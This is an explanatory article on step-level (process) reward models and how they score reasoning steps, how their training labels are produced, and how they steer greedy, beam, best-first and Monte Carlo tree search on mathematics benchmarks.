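# Step-level reward models as guides for tree search in language and vision-language reasoning

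## Reasoning as a tree of steps

A step-level reward model, more often called a process reward model (PRM), is a neural network that scores the individual steps of a worked solution. Researchers train PRMs to judge the output of language models and vision-language models. The scores can help to pick the best of several finished solutions, or to steer a solution while it is being written. In the second case, the model proposes several possible next steps, the PRM scores each one, and the system uses its remaining computation on the steps that score well. This is a form of tree search. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions as early as the 1950s.

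### From a chain to a tree

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield different solutions on different runs. On problems that require reasoning, the model usually writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that ends in an answer. Each step depends on the text before it, including any mistakes.

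Because of that dependence, an early error can make later steps wrong too. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.95 and never repairs a mistake, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), working with GPT-3 in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that solutions which veer off course "quickly become unrecoverable". Newer models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the assumption that they never do is too pessimistic for them.

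*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A chain that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 has made no arithmetic error, but it can no longer succeed, because no arithmetic on the remaining 10, 13 and 13 gives 24. When GPT-4 wrote single chains for 100 fairly hard puzzles, it solved 4% of them, and about 60% of the chains had failed by the end of the first step.

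The model can also propose several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 9 = 13. Either subtraction can still lead to 24, but the addition cannot. A system that recognises this can drop the addition and generate several continuations of each remaining step, which turns the chain into a tree. Yao and colleagues kept the five most promising candidates after each step, using GPT-4 itself to judge whether 24 was still reachable, and solved 74% of the puzzles.

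A tree with only four candidates at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ complete solutions, more than a million, so nobody generates the whole tree, and the search needs a score to choose which branches to extend. Yao and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the model can produce varied candidates and large enough that a judge can tell whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge. In mathematics, a step tends to be a line or a paragraph.

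### States, actions and values

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) model this tree as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choices. An action *a* is one reasoning step, a stretch of text that ends with an end-of-step marker. A state *s*, also called a prefix, is the problem together with all the steps so far, so the root of the tree is the problem alone. Taking action *a* in state *s* always leads to the state *s* ⊕ *a*, which is *s* with that step appended. A state is terminal once it contains a final answer. The reward *r*(*s*) is 1 if *s* is terminal and contains a correct solution with valid intermediate steps, and 0 otherwise.

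Written reasoning differs from most settings where engineers use search because its transitions are certain. A chess program has to allow for its opponent's reply, and a robot's wheels may slip, but in written reasoning the only chance event is which step the model proposes. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the "environment" as just the growing text. A system can therefore save any prefix and return to it exactly as it was.

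Each state also contains its entire history, so only one path leads to it, which makes the structure a tree. In the puzzle above, doing 13 − 9 before 10 − 4 leaves the same two numbers as doing them in the opposite order, but the two prefixes count as different states, so a search may explore both, duplicating work.

Cinquin and colleagues define the value of a state by working backwards from the ends of the tree:

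*v*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + max over *a* of *v*(*s* ⊕ *a*)

This *v* is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a correct solution and 0 if none does. More commonly, "value" means the probability that a particular model, continuing from the prefix, reaches a correct answer. If a model reaches a correct answer in three of ten rollouts (complete continuations sampled from the prefix), the estimated value is 0.3 under this second definition, but the value is 1 under the first if those three solutions are sound. The probability also depends on the model, since a stronger one can reach a correct answer from prefixes where a weaker one cannot.

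### Policies and verifiers

The model that proposes the next step is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. During a search, the system has no answer key and so doesn't know the true reward. It has to be estimated by a verifier, which can be any model or program that does this.

A proof checker can confirm a formal proof, and unit tests can catch most faulty code. Word problems and questions about diagrams come with no such program, so researchers train a model to check solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from complete solutions, each marked by whether its final answer was correct, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from marks on the individual steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators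 to find the first major mistake in each solution and marked every step before it as correct. Other researchers produce the marks automatically.

Unlike step labels, an outcome label doesn't show where a solution went wrong, so the outcome reward model (ORM) has to infer where the error is. Outcome labels can also be misleading, since some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and are still labeled correct.

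### Choosing among finished solutions

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N complete solutions independently and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. This can be seen as a trivial tree that branches only at the root. A PRM scores every step, so using one here requires a rule for combining the step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step probabilities. Other options are to take the lowest score or the last one.

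*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting, which samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer, without using a verifier. It works because correct solutions agree, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. It fails when the policy makes the same mistake most of the time, and it makes little sense for essays or proofs, where no two outputs match. Uesato and colleagues combined voting with a verifier by adding up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picking the answer with the largest total.

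Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N sampled solutions is correct. No method of choosing among those samples can solve a larger share. In the invented example below, a policy writes five solutions to each of five problems.

| Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Most common | Scored highest by verifier | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 7 | 12 (right) | 12 (right) | yes |
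| 5 | 8, 8, 8, 5, 3 | 8 (wrong) | 5 (right) | yes |
| 9 | 9, 9, 9, 4, 2 | 9 (right) | 4 (wrong) | yes |
| 30 | 6, 6, 6, 30, 11 | 6 (wrong) | 6 (wrong) | yes |
| 17 | 15, 15, 20, 1, 16 | 15 (wrong) | 20 (wrong) | no |

Coverage is 80%. Majority voting and best-of-5 each score 40% but solve different problems, and a single sample is right 36% of the time.

Real gaps can be wider than that. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition-style mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, accuracy with majority voting or a reward model improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods often failed to pick a correct solution when one had been sampled.

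High coverage does not always mean much, though. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question will pick the right answer at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time.

Drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with one of their verifiers improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, apparently because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. This is an example of over-optimization, in which selecting more strongly on an imperfect score stops improving the true quality of what is chosen, or lowers it.

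### The test sets

Six collections of problems recur throughout this literature.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. Cobbe and colleagues wrote it to test their verifiers.
- MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a harder collection. Lightman and colleagues held these back when they moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data.
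- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. An exam has only 15 problems, so one more correct answer lifts a score by nearly seven points.
- MathVista contains 6,141 questions about charts, geometric figures, photographs and other images, drawn from 31 datasets. Most papers report on a subset of 1,000. Crowd workers with at least a high-school education got 60.3% right, according to Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *MathVista*.
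- MathVision, or MATH-Vision, has 3,040 problems with images, in 16 subjects and at five levels of difficulty, as described in *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger* (2025). The problems are at competition level, and some authors, including those of *H-OPD* (2026), use a mini set of 304.
- MMMU consists of 11,500 college-level questions that mix text and images. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, took them from 30 subjects, grouped into six broad disciplines.

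Several of these benchmarks are no longer hard for the best models. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described GSM8K and MATH as no longer useful for telling frontier models apart, and reported that its o1 model scored 73.9% on the MathVista subset, well above the crowd workers. The benchmarks are still useful for comparing two ways of running the same model, usually a smaller one.

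### How the field got here, and what it has to settle

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues showed that returning the top-ranked of 100 solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A year later Uesato and colleagues added human feedback on single steps, but their PRM and ORM performed similarly on GSM8K, with final-answer errors of 14.1% and 14.8%. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more data, some 800,000 step labels, and their PRM clearly outperformed the ORM, picking a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. These results all came from ranking finished solutions. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) instead scored partial solutions during generation, using a prompted model rather than a trained one as the judge. Later models were trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 as a model that learns to recognise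 its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that similar behaviour emerged when a model was rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting; its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Reasoning models such as o1 do some of their backtracking inside a single chain, so an external search has fewer errors to correct. Choosing among finished solutions still helped o1. On the 2024 AIME, it averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 samples.

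The question for guided search is therefore whether, with the same amount of compute, scoring steps during generation gives better final answers than scoring finished solutions.

Comparing tree search with best-of-N sampling at equal compute requires counting the steps that the search discards. Suppose a search keeps four prefixes and samples six next steps for each. It generates 24 steps at every level and discards 20 of them. If all steps are about the same length, 24 complete solutions would take the same number of tokens, so the fair comparison is with best-of-24, and a comparison with best-of-4 favors the search. Scoring also takes compute. A PRM can grade every step of a finished solution in one pass, whereas a search has to stop and run the PRM at each level. Independent samples are also easy to generate in large parallel batches.

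The earliest evidence is mixed. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing after every step gave a final-answer error one to two percentage points higher than choosing among 96 full solutions. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues found that tree search solved 74% of puzzles, while 100 single chains per puzzle solved only 49%, even with a perfect selector. Partial solutions are easier to check in the Game of 24, which probably contributes to the difference. With three numbers left, a judge can try a few sums to see whether 24 is still possible, but a half-written solution to a word problem has no check that simple.

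## What a step score measures and how scorers are trained

A PRM gives each step a number, usually between 0 and 1. Its meaning depends on the labels in the model's training data. A score of 0.8 from one PRM may mean that the step is probably correct, while the same score from another may mean that the solution will probably succeed. This difference matters more in a search than in ranking finished solutions, because a search discards low-scoring prefixes without completing them.

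### Four meanings of a score

- Correctness is whether the step is valid, given the problem and the steps before it.
- Value is the probability that the policy, continuing from the prefix, reaches a correct answer.
- Progress, or advantage, is the value after the step minus the value before it.
- A weakest-link score rates a whole path by its worst step, so one wrong step makes the path wrong.

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a perimeter of 36, and suppose the policy solves it 70% of the time from scratch.

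| Step | Correct? | Value after it | Progress | All correct so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the width *w* and the length 2*w*. | yes | 0.70 | 0.00 | yes |
| 2. The perimeter is 6*w*, so 6*w* = 36. | yes | 0.90 | +0.20 | yes |
| 3. So *w* = 9. | no | 0.30 | −0.60 | no |
| 4. But 6 × 9 is 54, so *w* must be 6. | yes | 0.95 | +0.65 | no |

After step 4 the solution will almost certainly succeed, but strict weakest-link scoring would still reject it because of step 3. A step can also be correct but have a value of zero, as with the opening 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24.

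*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) reserves the name PRM for models that judge the current step and calls a model that predicts future success a value model. Most of the literature calls both PRMs.

### Labels from people

For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step also had to move the solution forward, and everything else was negative. These labels mostly measure correctness and partly measure progress. The labelers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Seeing a worked solution might have biased them toward one route. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

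At first the labelers built solutions by choosing each step from several candidates, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. Lightman and colleagues then had the labelers read complete solutions, stopping at the first negative step. The dataset therefore has little information about what happens after a mistake, including whether a later step repairs it.

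The team also chose which solutions to label, favoring those that reached a wrong answer but scored well with the current PRM, since the PRM must have missed a mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the human labelers, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, although 73% of the steps are correct.

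Software can replace the labelers when a step translates into formal logic. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes turning each step of a logic problem into a separate inference and checking it with Z3, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be satisfied. This translation is harder for most written mathematics than for logic problems.

### Labels from rollouts

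Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with rollouts. They cut each solution after every step and had a language model, which they called the completer, write eight complete continuations from that point. The training problems came with correct answers, so a program could check how each continuation ended. The results give two possible labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

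soft label = correct rollouts ÷ all rollouts

The soft label estimates the prefix's value for this completer. The hard label is closer to Cinquin and colleagues' stricter definition of value, in which a prefix has value 1 if any continuation succeeds.

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts matched the human marks 86% of the time. When the resulting PRM ranked 256 solutions per problem from a LLaMA2-70B policy, its top choice was correct for 44.5% of MATH-500, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K, but that comparison favored the rollout labels because the rollout dataset was four times larger and GPT-4 had written the PRM800K solutions, while the test solutions came from a LLaMA model.

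Rollouts take a lot of compute. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the compute needed with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. Like the soft label, OmegaPRM's estimate of a prefix's value is the fraction of rollouts that end correctly. If two of three do, the estimate is about 0.67.

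To find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer, OmegaPRM runs rollouts from the solution's midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It then repeats the process on the remaining piece. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the estimated success rate was 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so the algorithm placed the first error at step 7. This took three rounds of rollouts, while checking every step in order would have taken seven. For a solution with *M* steps and *k* rollouts per check, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*.

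The algorithm also stores its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It prioritizes rollouts that reached wrong answers from high-value prefixes, because these contain mistakes the policy can usually avoid. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way. They used the resulting PRM to weight a vote among solutions, which raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%, though voting alone would have produced some of that gain.

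### Why rollout labels mislead

A rollout label measures how often a policy succeeds from a prefix, which is a poor guide to whether the last step was correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but the policy repairs the mistake and reaches the correct answer in 30% of its rollouts. At least one of eight rollouts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, and the hard label will then mark the wrong step as correct. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 5% of the policy's rollouts succeed. All eight will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the hard label will then mark the correct step as wrong. Soft labels have the same problem, since on average the wrong step gets 0.30 and the correct one 0.05.

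More rollouts make the hard label more reliable for the correct step but less reliable for the wrong one. The repairable mistake gets a positive hard label 76% of the time with four rollouts and 94% with eight. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate beyond four rollouts. Binary search has the same weakness, because a single successful repair at the midpoint sends the search into the second half, past the real error.

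Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team measured the effect on trained PRMs. They used ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so a model cannot do well by approving everything. They also used each PRM to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets.

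| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The rollout-trained model did well on easy GSM8K problems, but on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH set it accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. This is consistent with the policy often failing to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems.

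The best-of-8 column gives nearly the opposite ranking, and majority voting, at 66.2%, beat all four PRMs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can reach the right answer through flawed steps, and that best-of-N rewards a PRM for overlooking those flaws. Many existing PRMs also tend to give their lowest score in a solution to the step with the final answer, which suggests they work partly as ORMs. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can judge an unfinished solution.

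Value is still a reasonable target for search, because a search has to find prefixes that are likely to succeed, and a mistake that the policy will repair does little harm. But the labels have to come from a policy similar to the one doing the search. If a weak completer produced the labels and a stronger policy runs the search, the scores will be too low for prefixes that only the stronger policy can finish.

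### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

To remedy this, the Qwen team ran rollouts on all 860,000 solutions and also had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each step. It kept a solution only if both methods located the error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed, but a PRM trained on this smaller set was far better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

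The filter also changed how hard and soft labels compared. In a larger experiment, it reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million. The two kinds of label gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were much better at error detection afterwards. A plausible reason is that requiring agreement with a judge removes many cases where value and correctness differ, so the remaining soft labels mostly add noise. The filter can't catch errors that both methods miss.

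### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposed that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the chance of success. If *V*(*s*) is the value of prefix *s*, and *s* ⊕ *a* is the prefix after adding step *a*, then

progress(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s* ⊕ *a*) − *V*(*s*)

The distinction between value and progress matters only when a search compares steps from different prefixes. Steps that branch from the same prefix have the same *V*(*s*), so progress and value rank them identically. But if one step raises the value from 0.80 to 0.82 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, a search by value keeps the first and a search by progress keeps the second. Rewarding progress therefore leads to more exploration, at the risk of abandoning a prefix that was already likely to succeed.

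The paper also argues that *V* should come from a "prover", a policy other than the one doing the search. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, describe the prover in this method as the current policy with four attempts. A policy that succeeds with probability *v* on one attempt succeeds at least once in four with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)⁴. If a step raises *v* from 0.1 to 0.2, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so a useful step on a hard problem stands out more. When *v* is 0.9, the prover almost always succeeds, so there is little progress left to measure.

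In 2024, search with these progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using ORMs and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from measuring progress rather than from scoring individual steps at all.

### Measuring how much a prefix helps

Zhou and colleagues measure the gain from an entire prefix. For a problem *x*, a prefix *p* and a small "student" model *s*, the gain is the student's success rate with the prefix minus its success rate without it:

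*g*ₛ(*x*, *p*) = *q*ₛ(*x*, *p*) − *q*ₛ(*x*, ∅)

The Prefix Utility Model is trained on 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of solutions to the same problem. The comparisons rank prefixes by their normalised gain, averaged over several students of different ability so that the score depends less on the quirks of any one student. Pairs on which the students disagree are discarded. Some pairs come from different points in one solution, and others are prefixes of similar length from different solutions. The model learns to give the more useful prefix a higher score. If it scores the first prefix Δ higher than the second, the predicted probability that the first is better is 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ)).

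Zhou and colleagues tested the model in beam search, which extends several prefixes at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for two policies. N is the number of candidates sampled at the start.

| Scorer | Qwen2.5-3B, N = 4 | Qwen2.5-3B, N = 100 | Llama-3.1-8B, N = 4 | Llama-3.1-8B, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with Math-Shepherd labels | 66.4% | 69.2% | 43.2% | 23.0% |
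| Value-ranking model | 65.6% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 53.0% |
| Conditional reward model | 67.6% | 74.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% |
| Prefix Utility Model | 71.8% | 78.0% | 57.4% | 73.6% |

The conditional reward model in the third row predicts where a solution first goes wrong and links that to the final answer. With Llama, the ordinary PRM's accuracy fell by almost half when the search had more candidates to choose from, which shows severe over-optimization. The Prefix Utility Model improved with a larger budget for both policies.

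The more likely causes are the use of several students and the direct comparison of prefixes from different solutions, which beam search also has to do. The subtraction in the formula probably isn't the cause. For one student and one problem, the success rate without a prefix is constant, so gain and value rank the prefixes in the same order.

### Allowing for mistakes and repairs

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, let a solution recover from an error. At each point the reasoning is either good, with no unresolved error, or bad. For step *t*, the model predicts a break probability α, the chance that the step turns good reasoning bad, and a repair probability β, the chance that it turns bad reasoning good. If *G* is the probability that the reasoning is good, then

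*G*ₜ = *G*ₜ₋₁ (1 − αₜ) + (1 − *G*ₜ₋₁) βₜ

The score of a prefix is its current *G*, which starts at *G*₀ = 1. If the first step has a break probability of 0.05, *G* falls to 0.95. A dubious second step with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1 lowers it to about 0.20. If the third step looks like a correction, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.7, *G* rises to about 0.75. With every β set to zero, *G* would be about 0.18 after the third step.

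This chain also lets the model learn from both step labels and outcome labels. Step labels train *G* at each labeled step, while an outcome label trains *G* at the end, and the training signal passes back through all the earlier break and repair predictions. Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of PRM800K with three times as many solutions that had only an outcome label.

They ran beam search on MATH-500 with a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, keeping four prefixes and sampling 4, 8 or 12 next steps from each. They also reported best-of-N results for the same policy, averaged over five values of N from 8 to 128.

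| Scorer | Beam, 4 next steps | Beam, 8 | Beam, 12 | Best-of-N, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with step labels only | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 76.0% |
| Model with outcome labels only | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen team's 7B PRM | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.9% |
| Reasoning state propagation | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 78.3% |

The new method was the best scorer for beam search in all three settings. Gan and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured beam-search accuracy, averaged over MATH-500 and a set of Chinese college-entrance problems. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points without the repair probability, 12.5 without the outcome labels, and only 2.7 without the step labels. Removing the step labels had a larger effect on ProcessBench, where the score fell by 9.6 points. Scorers seem to learn which prefixes will succeed from outcome labels, and where the errors are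 from step labels.

In the last column, beam search with the PRM trained only on step labels did worse than a single sample from the same policy, which was right 65.8% of the time. The same PRM was still useful for ranking finished solutions. Such a PRM may favor safe steps that make no progress, much like the neutral steps that left Lightman's labelers stuck. Every scorer except reasoning state propagation did better in best-of-N than in any of its beam searches. The best-of-N and beam search experiments did not match compute, so they don't show which method is more efficient.

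### Learning step scores from outcomes alone

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a PRM without step labels or rollouts, using only whether each solution's final answer is right. They assume that a solution fails exactly when it contains a wrong step, and the model must learn to identify that step.

The model predicts an error probability *p*ₜ for every prefix, and a formula combines these into one prediction for the whole solution. When Jia and colleagues tried taking the maximum, the model soon put nearly all of its error probability on the final step and turned into an ORM. They therefore use a weighted average, with each prefix weighted in proportion to *e*^(*p*ₜ/*T*). Every prefix gets some weight, so the model has to make useful predictions before the last step. A low temperature *T* brings the result close to the maximum, and a high one close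 to the plain average. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.87 when *T* is 0.2 and 0.52 when *T* is 1.

With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's method, 30.8 for OmegaPRM and 38.1 for the value-ranking model. But the value-ranking model scored higher on the two hardest of the four subsets. In best-of-N on MATH-500, the method scored 55.2%, averaged over three policies and three values of N, against 53.8% for Math-Shepherd's method and 50.2% for majority voting. Jia and colleagues did not test the method in a tree search.

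The method still trails PRMs trained on human step labels. Its central assumption also fails when a later step repairs an error. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted steps before scoring, so that the input contains only the reasoning still in use, but they have not tried this.

### Combining the scores of several steps

When a system ranks whole solutions, the rule for combining their step scores can change which one ranks first. In this invented example, the highest number in each column marks the top-ranked solution.

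| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

Solution A ranks first by minimum and average score. B ranks first by product because it is short, and C ranks first by last score because that rule doesn't count its doubtful second step.

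The right rule for combining step scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If the scores are values, the last one already covers the entire prefix, and multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. A prefix whose value stays at 0.5 for four steps has an even chance of success, but the product of its scores is about 0.06. Progress scores should be added, since their sum is the final value minus the starting value. The minimum is suitable when a solution is only as good as its worst step.

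Wang and colleagues take the minimum step score, and Gan and colleagues take the last, which in their method already includes any repairs. Jia and colleagues use the product for models that output probabilities and the minimum for models whose scores have no fixed scale. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, who got 78.2% accuracy with the product and 77.6% with the minimum when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found the average better than the minimum or the sum, but for a different task, selecting solutions for reinforcement learning. Some systems also combine different kinds of score. AlphaLLM, as Wei and colleagues describe it, rates each node of its search tree by a weighted sum of a value estimate, a PRM score and an ORM score.

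Multiplying step scores also penalizes longer prefixes in a search. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step prefix has a product of 0.77 and a ten-step prefix has 0.60. A search that always extends the highest-scoring prefix would therefore choose the shorter one, even though the longer one is just as sound and closer to an answer.

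## How step scores steer a tree search

Guided search algorithms differ mainly in which prefixes they keep after the PRM scores them and whether they can return to a prefix they passed over.

In an invented example, the policy has written three possible first steps for solving a problem. The PRM scores step A at 0.9, B at 0.7 and C at 0.6, but only B can lead to the correct answer.

### Greedy selection

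Greedy selection keeps the highest-scoring next step, discards the others and repeats until the solution is complete. In the example it keeps A, and after that it can't succeed, however accurate the PRM's later scores are.

Cinquin and colleagues point out that greedy selection would be optimal if the PRM ranked steps by their true chance of success and the search could consider every possible step. A policy can write far too many different steps for that, so the search has to decide when to stop sampling. They tried a rule from economics, which samples another step only while the expected improvement is larger than a cost *c*:

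E[max(0, *f* − *m*)] > *c*

Here *m* is the best score so far and *f* is the unknown score of the next sample. Suppose *c* is 0.05 and a new step has a 20% chance of scoring 0.95 and otherwise brings no improvement. If the best score so far is 0.6, the expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, so the search samples again. If the best score is 0.8, the expected improvement is 0.03, so the search stops. In practice, the search must estimate these chances from earlier scores. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, a search using this rule with *c* = 0.05 generated 90 million tokens, compared with 187 million for a greedy search that always sampled 20 steps.

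### Beam search

Beam search keeps several prefixes at once. The version in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) has two settings, *N* and *M*, and works as follows:

1. Sample *N* first steps.
2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the *N*/*M* prefixes with the highest scores.
4. Sample *M* next steps from each of these, which makes *N* prefixes again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.

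With *N* = 16 and *M* = 4, the search keeps four prefixes per round and tries four continuations of each. It ends with up to *N* finished solutions and picks an answer by weighted vote. The PRM's scores determine both which prefixes are removed during the search and how much weight each solution gets in the vote. The paper calls *M* the beam width, but "width" often means the number of prefixes kept, as it does in the example below.

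A beam of width two keeps A and B and drops C. Suppose it then samples two next steps from each. Whether it keeps any continuation of B depends on how the PRM scores the steps that follow A.

| Scores after A | Scores after B | Prefixes the beam keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.65 | both from B |
| 0.85, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.65 | both from A |

In the first row, the PRM's scores drop one step after the bad choice, and the search recovers. In the second row, they stay high, and the search loses the only route to the answer. A beam of width two guarantees only one more step for later scores to reveal the PRM's mistake. Hugging Face examined the trees from its own beam searches in *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) and found that one high-scoring step could take over the entire beam.

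This algorithm reduces to best-of-*N* when *M* = 1. The search then keeps all *N* prefixes and adds one step to each, so it never branches after the root or discards a prefix. It produces *N* independent solutions, and the PRM's scores matter only at the end. If *M* = *N*, the search keeps a single prefix and becomes greedy selection. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) instead describes best-of-*N* as a beam search of depth one and width *N*, in which a whole solution counts as one step.

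### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a list, called the frontier, of every prefix it has not yet extended, and always extends the one with the highest score. A prefix stays on the list until the search extends it, so the search can return to earlier prefixes.

In the example, the search extends A first. If the next steps score 0.50 and 0.40, B becomes the best prefix on the list, at 0.7, and the search returns to it. If they score 0.85 and 0.80, the search stays below A, but B remains on the list in case the scores fall later. The search stops at the first final answer it reaches, so a path below A can end it with a wrong answer.

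The ability to go back can also keep a search from finishing. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, best-first search reached a final answer only 53% of the time, or 57% when it also took depth into account, compared with at least 96% for greedy selection, beam search and MCTS. This is probably because long prefixes often score lower than short ones that the search has not yet extended, so the search keeps returning to the start of the tree until it runs out of budget.

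Some methods try to account for how much of the path remains. Wei and colleagues describe several based on A\*, a classic route-finding algorithm. These rank each prefix by *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* measures the path so far, for example by combining its step scores, and *h* estimates the remainder.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs many trials instead of committing to a prefix after one score. It records the result of each trial and uses the averages to decide where the next one should go. Each trial has four phases.

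- In selection, the search starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a node with no children yet.
- In expansion, the policy writes one or more next steps from that node.
- In evaluation, the search estimates how good a new node is, either by a rollout to a final answer or directly from a value estimate.
- In backpropagation, it adds the result to the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

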